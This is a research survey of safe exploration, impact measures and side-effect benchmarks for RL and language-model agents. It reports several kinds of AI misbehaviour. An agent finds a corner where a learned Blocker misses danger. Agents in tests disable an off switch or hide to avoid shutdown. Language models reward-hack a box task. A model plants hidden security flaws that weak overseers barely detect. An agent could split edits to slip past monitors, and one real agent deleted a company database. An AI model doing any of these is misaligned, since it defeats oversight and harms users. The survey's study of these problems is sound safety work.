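Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, introduced another count: the number of steps on which the agent's policy is significantly worse than the best possible policy from its current state. A slow learner has a high count even if it never does any harm, while a catastrophe may add as little as one step. For example, if a car crashes on its first step and can do nothing afterwards, every policy is equally good from then on, so no later step is counted.

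*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) counts manual resets, the times a person has to put the robot or its surroundings back in order. The agent learns two policies together, one for doing the task and one for returning to the starting position. Before each action, the reset policy estimates its chance of undoing the result. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy blocks the action and takes the robot back to the start. The agent calls for a person only after its own attempts to reset have failed.

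In a simulated task of pushing a puck to a target, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets, though ordinary training learned somewhat faster. With a simulated cheetah running along a clifftop, the method needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and earned a higher reward. In a small grid world, making the agent more cautious cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. Too much caution stopped some versions of the agent from exploring at all.

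The number of resets is a practical measure because resets are easy to count and each one takes up working time. But Eysenbach and colleagues concede that they treat all resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Ray and colleagues object that a rule against irreversible actions also forbids good ones, such as sending an email the user asked for.

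### Counting catastrophes and the hours spent preventing them

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn without causing any catastrophes, which they define as actions the human overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. They chose a catastrophe for each of three Atari games, such as letting the paddle in Pong get too close to the bottom of the screen. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic move. A second program, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

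Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the player can die in more varied ways, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy level, and after 16 million frames it found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger.

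The researchers also tried a large penalty without any blocking. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. The agent apparently forgot how bad the penalty was after going long enough without one. A period without catastrophes is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe while it is still learning.

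The experiment's other count is human labour. The time a person must spend is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per decision, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see attempted, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that behaved this well from the start would take about 110 days.

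Saunders and colleagues conclude that a more sample-efficient agent can sometimes increase the human labor required, because it quickly stops providing examples of what to block. It might also save time by reaching every part of a game sooner.

### Agents that must try everything

There is also a theoretical limit on how safely an agent can explore by itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ that a computer could in principle simulate,

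$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the agent's expected future reward, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest expected future reward any policy could achieve from the same point. This is a modest requirement, because an agent in a trap where its actions can't affect its future reward is already optimal.

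Even so, the theorem says that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. The result depends on three assumptions:

- The agent must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so it cannot rule any of them out in advance. The environment never restarts.
- The real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings close to the maximum reward forever.
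- For destruction to be certain, it must remain possible. Situations must keep recurring in which some fixed sequence of behaviour would destroy the agent with at least a probability $\varepsilon$.

In the proof, suppose the agent has tried some behaviour 50 times and then stops for good. Some possible environment matches everything it has seen so far, but gives maximum reward forever after the 51st try. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try again. The same argument applies after any number of tries, so the agent tries everything infinitely often, including whatever might destroy it. If each try of a dangerous behaviour is fatal with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the exposure model applies with an unlimited number of dangerous actions, and the agent's chance of survival falls to zero.

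The theorem does not specify when the destruction would happen, and it could be long after any real system has stopped running. The theorem also does not apply to agents that accept they may miss something good. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them made this choice as a child, when he wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly and decided not to try it.

"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. However, it has to consider every computable environment, which no real computer could do.

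### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a guarantee for an agent that can consult a mentor and does not need to consider every possible world. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

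which is its chance of getting through all $T$ steps safely. Ordinary learning theory would use the sum or the average instead, but over a long run an agent can have an excellent average and still a poor chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows. They first prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, any agent that asks this rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would, because situations can vary so much that the agent learns nothing about most of them from advice about one.

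The guarantee therefore needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The second, called local generalisation, is that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent, which never needs to see a cost signal, combines two methods. It learns to imitate the mentor, which limits the number of mistakes, and it asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has asked about, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

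The guarantee is weak when it takes many numbers to describe each situation. With $n$ numbers, ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the limit on the share of steps with a question like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. After a million steps, these limits are 1% and 10% if $n = 1$, but 52% and 72% if $n = 10$. With $n = 10$, the second limit would not fall to 10% until the agent had taken $10^{42}$ steps. These figures show only how the limits scale, and a real agent might do much better.

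The later paper by Plaut and colleagues, which contains the "Heaven or Hell" example, extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. Both guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, so they offer little protection if the mentor is careless.

### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent explores within a single job, by trying a command, reading the error message and trying something else. It starts with a lot of knowledge from training, so it does not have to delete a database to learn that deletion is dangerous. It is also not required to keep trying everything forever. The theorem on traps therefore describes today's agents poorly, but it is a good reason not to reward an agent for trying every option when some of them are irreversible.

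The separation of reward from cost applies much better to agent safety evaluations. An evaluator can report task success and harm as two numbers, and can count harm throughout the run instead of only in the final state. If an agent publishes a private file and removes it a minute later, the final state won't show the leak, but someone may already have copied the file.

The main difficulty in applying this research to software agents is that their environments provide no cost signal. Safety Gym adds 1 to the cost whenever the robot hits a gremlin, but a database that executes a mistaken deletion only reports that the command succeeded. The evaluator has to define the cost and will overlook some kinds of damage, just as hitting certain vases in Safety Gym adds nothing to the cost. The unsafe step is also not a natural unit for these agents. An average limit of 25 per episode may suit a robot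 brushing past obstacles, but a company would not set an allowance for deleted customer tables.

A learner in Safety Gym can make most of its mistakes early and then stop, but a deployed language model's weights usually stay fixed between jobs. Unless someone retrains the model or gives it notes, a mistake in one company's database does not make it safer in the next. Its total harm then grows with the number of jobs, so harm per job is more informative than a cost rate averaged over training.

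Resets and requests for help are easier measures to adopt. A company can count how often its staff have to restore something an agent changed, and how long each repair takes. It can also count requests for help, but separately from harm, because an agent that asks before every action is safe but nearly useless. Training an automatic blocker would take longer. If one tool call in 100,000 were harmful and a person needed ten seconds to judge each call, collecting 120 harmful examples would take 3.8 years of continuous work.

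Knowing when to ask is harder for these agents than the theory assumes, because actions that look alike can have very different results. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the situation probably looked to it like many harmless jobs in a test environment, so a rule to ask only in unfamiliar situations might not have stopped it.

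## How can side effects be measured without listing them in advance?

An impact measure scores how much an agent has changed the world, and it doesn't require a list of forbidden changes. It relies on features that many bad side effects share, such as being hard to undo, so it may detect damage that no designer thought of. The cost signals in safe exploration do require a list, because someone must decide before training that, for example, hitting a vase is unsafe but touching a wall is not.

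### Reward minus impact

Because nobody can list everything a robot might damage, Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent a limited budget of it. Most later proposals have the form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

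Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified for the task, $s_t$ is the actual state, and $b_t$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The function $d$ measures how far $s_t$ deviates from $b_t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

A simple measure would count the differences between the current state and the starting state. The count depends on how the designer describes the state. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a spinning fan can be described as either constant or constantly changing. A company database that adds a line to a log every second has the same problem.

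Another idea was to penalise the agent's empowerment, a measure of its influence over its surroundings. Empowerment is how much information the agent's choice of actions can carry about the future state. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. Penalising empowerment could also lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, add that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions, which is also the weakness of counting actions.

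### Three baselines

The starting state is the easiest baseline to record, and it works if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, it can give the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a grid world in which the agent has to walk to a goal while a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

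The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. If a customer would have eaten the sushi on a conveyor belt anyway, the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break, the vase counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent can remove that deviation by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

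Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This method penalizes each change once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. Both papers deal with this by simulating the future from both the actual state and the baseline, with the agent doing nothing in either simulation. Krakovna and colleagues concede that doing nothing is a poor standard for some tasks. For an agent driving on a winding road, inaction leads to a crash at almost any moment. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled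 in the crash anyway.

### Two measures of deviation

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another 99.

Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In a world without chance, it equals $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the smallest number of steps from $x$ to $y$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, it is zero. With $b_t$ as the baseline state, as before, and $n$ as the number of possible states, the measure is

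$$d_{\text{reach}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\ R(b_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big)$$

The stepwise version uses the stepwise inaction baseline and averages reachability over the two simulated futures, giving later moments less weight.

The relative reachability penalty increases with the amount of damage, but not in proportion. Suppose an agent can delete records from a database of 50,000 customers but cannot restore them, and $\gamma = 1$. From the full database, it can reach every subset of the records. Deleting one record puts half of those subsets out of reach, and deleting two puts three quarters out of reach. The penalty is therefore 0.5 for deleting one record and just under 1 for deleting all 50,000. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily, which could correct this, but someone would have to supply the weights.

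Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which are goals the agent is not trying to achieve. For each auxiliary goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes relative to doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

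$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Turner and colleagues divide this by $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing, and multiply the result by $\lambda$. The goals can be random, because an action such as breaking a factory machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified.

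Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalise it for hiding.

A later review, *Low impact agency* (2023), treats both measures as forms of one penalty, a weighted sum of changes in value. Relative reachability has one goal for each state and counts only losses in value.

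### AUP on a grid of six cells

Consider a grid with two rows of three cells. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right. A vase stands in the top middle cell and breaks if the agent steps there. The agent can reach its goal in two moves by going over the vase, or in four by going along the bottom row.

In this example, the agent has three auxiliary goals: reaching the bottom left cell, reaching the bottom right cell, and standing in the bottom middle cell while the vase is intact. Each goal is worth $0.99^k$ if the agent needs $k$ moves to achieve it, and zero if the agent can no longer achieve it. At the start, the third goal is two moves away, so it is worth 0.980. If the agent steps on the vase, that goal's value falls to zero.

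Adding up the changes after each move gives these totals, without the division by total ability:

| | Over the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 2 | 4 |
| Change for the bottom left goal | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Change for the bottom right goal | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Change for the goal with the vase | 0.980 | 0.040 |
| Average | 0.340 | 0.040 |

Suppose reaching the top right earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.02. Without a penalty, the agent earns 0.96 by breaking the vase and 0.92 by going around it. It goes around once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.13, because 0.13 times the difference in penalties is about 0.04, the same as the difference in points. Above about 23, it stays where it is.

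Removing the third goal changes the average penalty to 0.020 for breaking the vase and 0.040 for going around it. None of the remaining goals involves the vase, so the penalty reflects only the agent's movements, much like an action count. AUP therefore needs auxiliary goals that the side effects would disturb, even though it doesn't need a list of those effects.

### Tests in small grid worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* provides the standard small test. A box blocks the agent's shortest path to a goal. Pushing the box down leaves it stuck in a corner, while pushing it to the right takes longer but lets the agent move it back. The agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses one per step. A hidden score subtracts a further 10 points if the box ends up in a corner, or 5 if it ends up against a continuous wall.

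In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the unsafe path earns 45 visible points and a hidden score of 35, while the safe path scores 43 on both. The safe path therefore takes seven steps, compared with five for the unsafe path. If five steps were the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3's formula, the safe path would score 51% and the unsafe path 100%.

The original study trained two ordinary learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to earn a high reward regardless of whether they could move the box back.

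Krakovna and colleagues then trained agents with different combinations of baseline and deviation measure on the sushi, vase and box tasks, with 20 repetitions of each. These are some of the results with discounting:

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box movable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
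| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difficulty of returning | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |

AUP's measure also passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. However, the researchers tried eight penalty strengths for each combination and kept the one with the best hidden score. The table therefore shows what each formula can achieve when someone already knows which behaviour is safe.

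Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, including one in which the agent could disable its own off switch. The full version of AUP, with 30 random auxiliary goals, passed all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed two. Turner and colleagues attribute the failures to the baseline and to counting only losses, and they expect the method would pass with AUP's design choices. On the box task, AUP needed only five random goals.

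A version of AUP without simulated futures failed the off-switch test. The agent had two steps to disable the switch, so it could do nothing on the first and still disable it on the second. It therefore appeared to lose almost nothing by waiting. In the paper's example, with a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch on the first step is 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give a penalty of 250.

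### SafeLife

These grids have a few dozen states and one obvious side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test built from Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One disturbance can therefore spread across the board.

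The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells, and then has to find the exit. The board also contains green patterns that do not affect the agent's reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with those on a board where the agent never acted. It measures how many cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other, so displacing a pattern slightly adds less to the score than destroying it. Because some boards create new cells at random, the score uses averages over 1,000 successive states, both with and without the agent.

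They trained agents with the PPO algorithm and a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. These are the averages over 100 levels in which the agent had to remove patterns and nothing appeared at random:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Task performance | Steps | Side effects (1 = maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 69 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 70% | 153 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 53% | 562 | 0.10 |

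The agent with the fewest side effects took eight times as many steps as the one with the most. Some of those steps came from agents that got stuck, because runs weren't cut off until about 1,000 steps. Even so, an action-efficiency score would have ranked the three agents in the opposite order from a safety score.

On boards with random growth, the penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ raised disruption of the randomly growing yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new cells to return the board to its starting state. When the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

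AUP did better in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used a single auxiliary goal, which they obtained by training a neural network to compress each view of the board into one number. The agent's auxiliary goal was to make that number large. Nothing in this process told the agent that green cells mattered. Compared with PPO without a penalty, the results were:

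| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, random growth | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

On the boards with more green cells, AUP took about 780 steps per run and PPO took 472. On the boards with random growth, AUP took a third fewer steps than PPO. AUP reduced side effects in both cases, so the number of steps did not indicate the amount of damage.

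The researchers mostly tested agents on the small sets of boards the agents had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training boards. They were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. When they raised $\lambda$ above 0.5, the agent eventually stopped moving.

AUP improves on the simple penalty partly because it only lightly penalizes changes the agent can quickly undo. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on this penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, any goal's value differs between those states by at most a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of the maximum, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With their discount factor of 0.97, a change that takes two steps to make and two to undo can change any goal's value by at most 6% of the maximum. The agent could therefore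 push a crate aside and put it back later with little penalty.

### Objections and replies

Lindner and colleagues criticize all three parts of the formula. They object to inaction baselines because doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway. An expert could write a safe default policy to replace inaction, but that takes time and is not always possible.

They also think the stepwise baseline removes too much of the incentive to undo things. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulated future. It gets no credit for closing the door behind it, although its owner would want the door closed.

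One reply, which Krakovna and other colleagues proposed in 2020, is to use the ordinary inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains complete. The agent would then close the door but would not put a rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that the continuing reward might outweigh new side effects, that some tasks have no final state, and that the agent would have a reason to avoid shutdown. They would prefer a causal model that separates the consequences of finishing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the changes it made along the way, but nobody has such a model for most real environments.

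In a chaotic environment where any movement eventually changes the weather, every action has a large impact, so the agent will do nothing unless the penalty is too weak to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes instead of two particular futures. SafeLife's score does something similar by averaging over 1,000 states, although it is used only for testing.

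In their strongest example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It can use a reaction that produces a little toxic waste or one that produces a lot of oxygen. The system chooses the toxic reaction because it produces less waste, and no value of $\lambda$ corrects this. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that reflect the value of clean air and water, but would then have to anticipate the harms that the impact measure was supposed to detect.

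Choosing $\lambda$ can be difficult too. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does useful work. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer lowering $\lambda$ skips it, going from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In the six-cell grid the range was wide, from 0.13 to 23. In SafeLife's levels with random growth, where agents had to build patterns, performance fell from 29% to 3% as $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 1.5.

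### Does splitting an action change the penalty?

Whether an agent deletes 4,000 records with one command or with 4,000, the impact penalty may hardly differ at all.

Take one auxiliary goal, and suppose that nothing changes except through the agent's actions. If a single action changes the goal's value from $V_0$ to $V_2$, the stepwise penalty is $|V_2 - V_0|$. If the agent makes the same change in two actions, passing through $V_1$, the total is

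$$|V_1 - V_0| + |V_2 - V_1| \ \ge\ |V_2 - V_0|$$

The two sides are equal when $V_1$ lies between $V_0$ and $V_2$. Splitting the work therefore cannot reduce the total, and increases it only when $V$ goes back and forth.

This result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state or ordinary inaction, the agent receives a penalty for the same deviation at every step until the run ends. If it breaks a vase on the first of 20 steps, it receives 20 penalties, but if it does so on the last step, it receives one. A run with more steps then has a higher total penalty even if the damage is the same.

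Dividing the penalty by the agent's total ability, as Turner and colleagues did in 2019, also makes it depend on the number of steps. Suppose a deletion halves that ability. The penalty is 0.5 for a single command, $0.25/1 + 0.25/0.75 = 0.58$ for two equal steps, and about 0.69 for a very large number of small steps. Splitting a gain in ability into steps lowers the penalty instead. Doubling the ability is penalized by 1 in a single action but only about 0.69 in many small ones, so an agent that doubled its ability by gradually acquiring access to a company's systems would receive a penalty almost a third smaller. The SafeLife version of AUP leaves out this division.

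### Language models as agents and overseers

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the box task to four language models as a grid of text characters. The prompt listed the possible moves but not the goal or any safety rule. The visible score exceeded the hidden one by an average of 6.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 9.5 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with the other two models in between. Since the largest possible hidden penalty is 10, even GPT-5-mini must have left the box in a bad position in at least 64% of runs. Newer models, or models told to protect the box, may do better. Training smaller models on the visible reward in other gridworlds raised that reward without improving the hidden score.

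Nobody can calculate exact values of $Q_i$ for an agent that edits a large software project. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replace them with scores from any source, such as smaller language models that rate a proposed action. The main agent suggests several actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. One of them is a cautious default, $a_0$. Each overseer $i$ gives every action a score $q_i$, and the penalty is

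$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The system chooses the action with the highest $U - \lambda_t\Delta$. It then finds out whether the action did harm and adjusts the strength of the penalty:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a harmless one, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will accept, and $\eta$ controls the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the increase from one harmful action. If more than one action in 20 does harm, $\lambda$ keeps rising and the agent becomes more cautious.

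Overman and Bayati prove that after $T$ decisions the rate of harm is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value and $\bar\lambda$ is a value high enough that the agent always chooses the default. If $\bar\lambda$ were 3 and $\lambda_0$ were 0, the excess over the target after 300 decisions would be at most 3.7 percentage points. The proof assumes that the default is always harmless and that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from it. It does not assume that future tasks resemble past ones.

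The researchers tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the lowest-effort patch was the default. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told the model to hide a security flaw in the highest-effort patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

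| Method | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved | Solved by random choice at the same flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The last column is not part of the experiment. For comparison, it gives the calculated result of ignoring the overseers and using the high-effort patch for a random share of problems and the default for the rest. The overseers improved on this by at most 1.2 percentage points, or about four problems out of 300. The method met its targets because the feedback made the agent more cautious after each flaw, so meeting them is weak evidence that the overseers could recognise flaws.

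The overseers seem to have contributed more in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games labeled for 13 kinds of ethical violation. In one game, a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% of steps to 12.7%, and the average reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0 without a penalty. A target of 5% reduced violations to 6.2% but also lowered the reward to 39.5, not much above the 35.0 the agent earned by always choosing the least harmful option.

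The penalty doesn't need a list of harms, but adjusting $\lambda$ does, because the system must know whether each action did harm. In the coding test, the researchers knew because they had planted the flaws, and in the games they used the 13 labels. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in real use this information may be rare or come from an unreliable judge. They also say the method suits harms with a tolerable long-run rate, not very rare catastrophes. If a company lost its database on the first harmful action, making the agent more cautious afterwards would help little.

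Splitting an action is also a more serious problem here than in the original AUP. If the overseers use a coarse scale, an edit may be too small to change any of their scores and would incur no penalty. An agent could in principle assemble a security flaw from several such edits. The target is a rate per decision, so an agent that makes many harmless decisions can do more harm in total without exceeding it.

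### Training an agent and grading one

Many of these objections are about incentives, so they matter most when an impact measure is used to train or steer an agent. Training rewards any behavior that lowers the penalty, including putting the vase back on the belt. If evaluators use the measure only to grade a finished agent, the agent can't have learned to exploit the measure's loopholes during training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* and SafeLife both reserve their side-effect scores for testing for this reason. The incentives would return if developers later trained their agents on those scores.

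Grading also removes the need to choose $\lambda$, since an evaluator can report task success and impact as separate numbers. But a bad baseline can produce a wrong grade. If the baseline is the starting state, every email that arrives while an agent tidies a mailbox counts as the agent's impact. An evaluator can avoid this by running a second copy of the test environment without the agent, as SafeLife does, and can average over several runs if events are partly random. But if the agent's job is to keep a server running, the server in the second copy may crash, and the agent's success will then count as a large impact.

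The chemical plant objection applies to grading as much as to training. A measure that counts changed files would give a worse grade to an agent that left 1,000 temporary files behind than to one that deleted the only copy of the company's accounts. Reachability handles this case better, because anyone can delete the temporary files but nobody can recover the accounts. It also gives credit for a backup, which adds a write but keeps the old state reachable. But calculating it exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible for a real computer, so an evaluator would have to choose a few important states to check.

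In training, the reward for a task can outweigh the penalty for changes the task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette in Krakovna and colleagues' example. But if an evaluator reports impact separately when grading an agent, no reward offsets the changes the user wanted. Deleting 4,000 old customer records would get roughly the same impact score as deleting 4,000 recent ones, unless the evaluator also recorded which deletions the user had authorised.

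## How do current tests of language-model agents detect side effects?

Current tests look for side effects in four ways. They compare the state before and after a run, check each write against a set the user authorised, look for particular effects that the designers have forbidden, or ask a language model to judge the trace. Each method overlooks some kinds of damage. The agent that removes old customers from a company's database could cause trouble in at least these ways:

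| What the agent does | Comparing the whole final state | Checking writes against an authorised set | Looking for forbidden effects | Asking a model to judge the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes old customers, and the database automatically deletes their invoices | Detects it | Misses it if the test checks only the agent's commands | Detects it if the designer listed it | May miss it, because no command mentions invoices |
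| Publishes the customer list and removes it a minute later | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it if the designer listed it and the test covers the whole run | Probably detects it |
| Reads staff salaries it does not need | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the designer listed it | May detect it |
| Tries to delete the invoice table, but the database refuses | Misses it | Misses it if the test ignores failed commands | Detects it if the designer listed the attempt | Probably detects it |

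### Comparing states

AppWorld, a benchmark from 2024, gives agents simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small language models, the apps hold 370,000 rows of data on about 100 users, and an agent can call 457 functions to read or change them. After each of the 750 tasks, a program checks the final database against handwritten conditions. Some of these conditions test for unexpected changes, which is why *Task Success Is Not Enough* calls AppWorld the closest earlier benchmark to its own.

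τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, compares the final database with the one a correct run would produce. If an agent refunds the right order but also cancels another, the two databases differ and the agent fails. But an agent that does nothing also fails, so the score does not separate harmful agents from unhelpful ones. Rabanser and colleagues dealt with this by grading the severity of rule violations separately.

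Checking only the final state can also miss what the agent did along the way. In *BeSafe-Bench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents on 1,312 tasks involving websites, Android phones and simulated robots. They started from ordinary tasks, in which the user has no bad intentions, and had GPT-5 add one of nine kinds of risk, such as the chance of leaking private data. They used fixed rules and a GPT-5 judge to determine whether the agent finished the task and whether it triggered the risk.

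The researchers tested five models that planned a robot's household work, and separated safety conditions that applied during the task from those that applied at the end. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct met 74% of the end conditions, the best result of the five, but only 9% of the conditions during the task, the worst result. A robot that left a stove burning while it worked in another room, then came back and turned it off, would likewise fail a condition during the task but meet the one at the end.

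### Looking for forbidden effects

ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, scores agents by milestones, which are events a correct run must include, and minefields, which it must not include. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to tests it writes for whatever tools a company has connected to its agents. One agent first completes a task on the live tools. A language model then turns the record of that run into a list of required effects, and it can add minefields such as a destructive write or a write to the wrong target. Other agents attempt the task in a replay of the recorded session, and any agent that triggers a minefield fails, however well it did the rest.

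The researchers generated 750 tasks from 121 sets of tools and tested 24 models. A model got credit for a task only if it succeeded three times in a row, and the best models solved about half. These scores mostly measure competence, because only 12% of the tasks change any data. The replay also limits how well the test can detect damage, because a call that is not in the recording returns an error and changes nothing. Extra calls do not lower the agent's score, so an agent could try a destructive command that nobody had forbidden and still pass.

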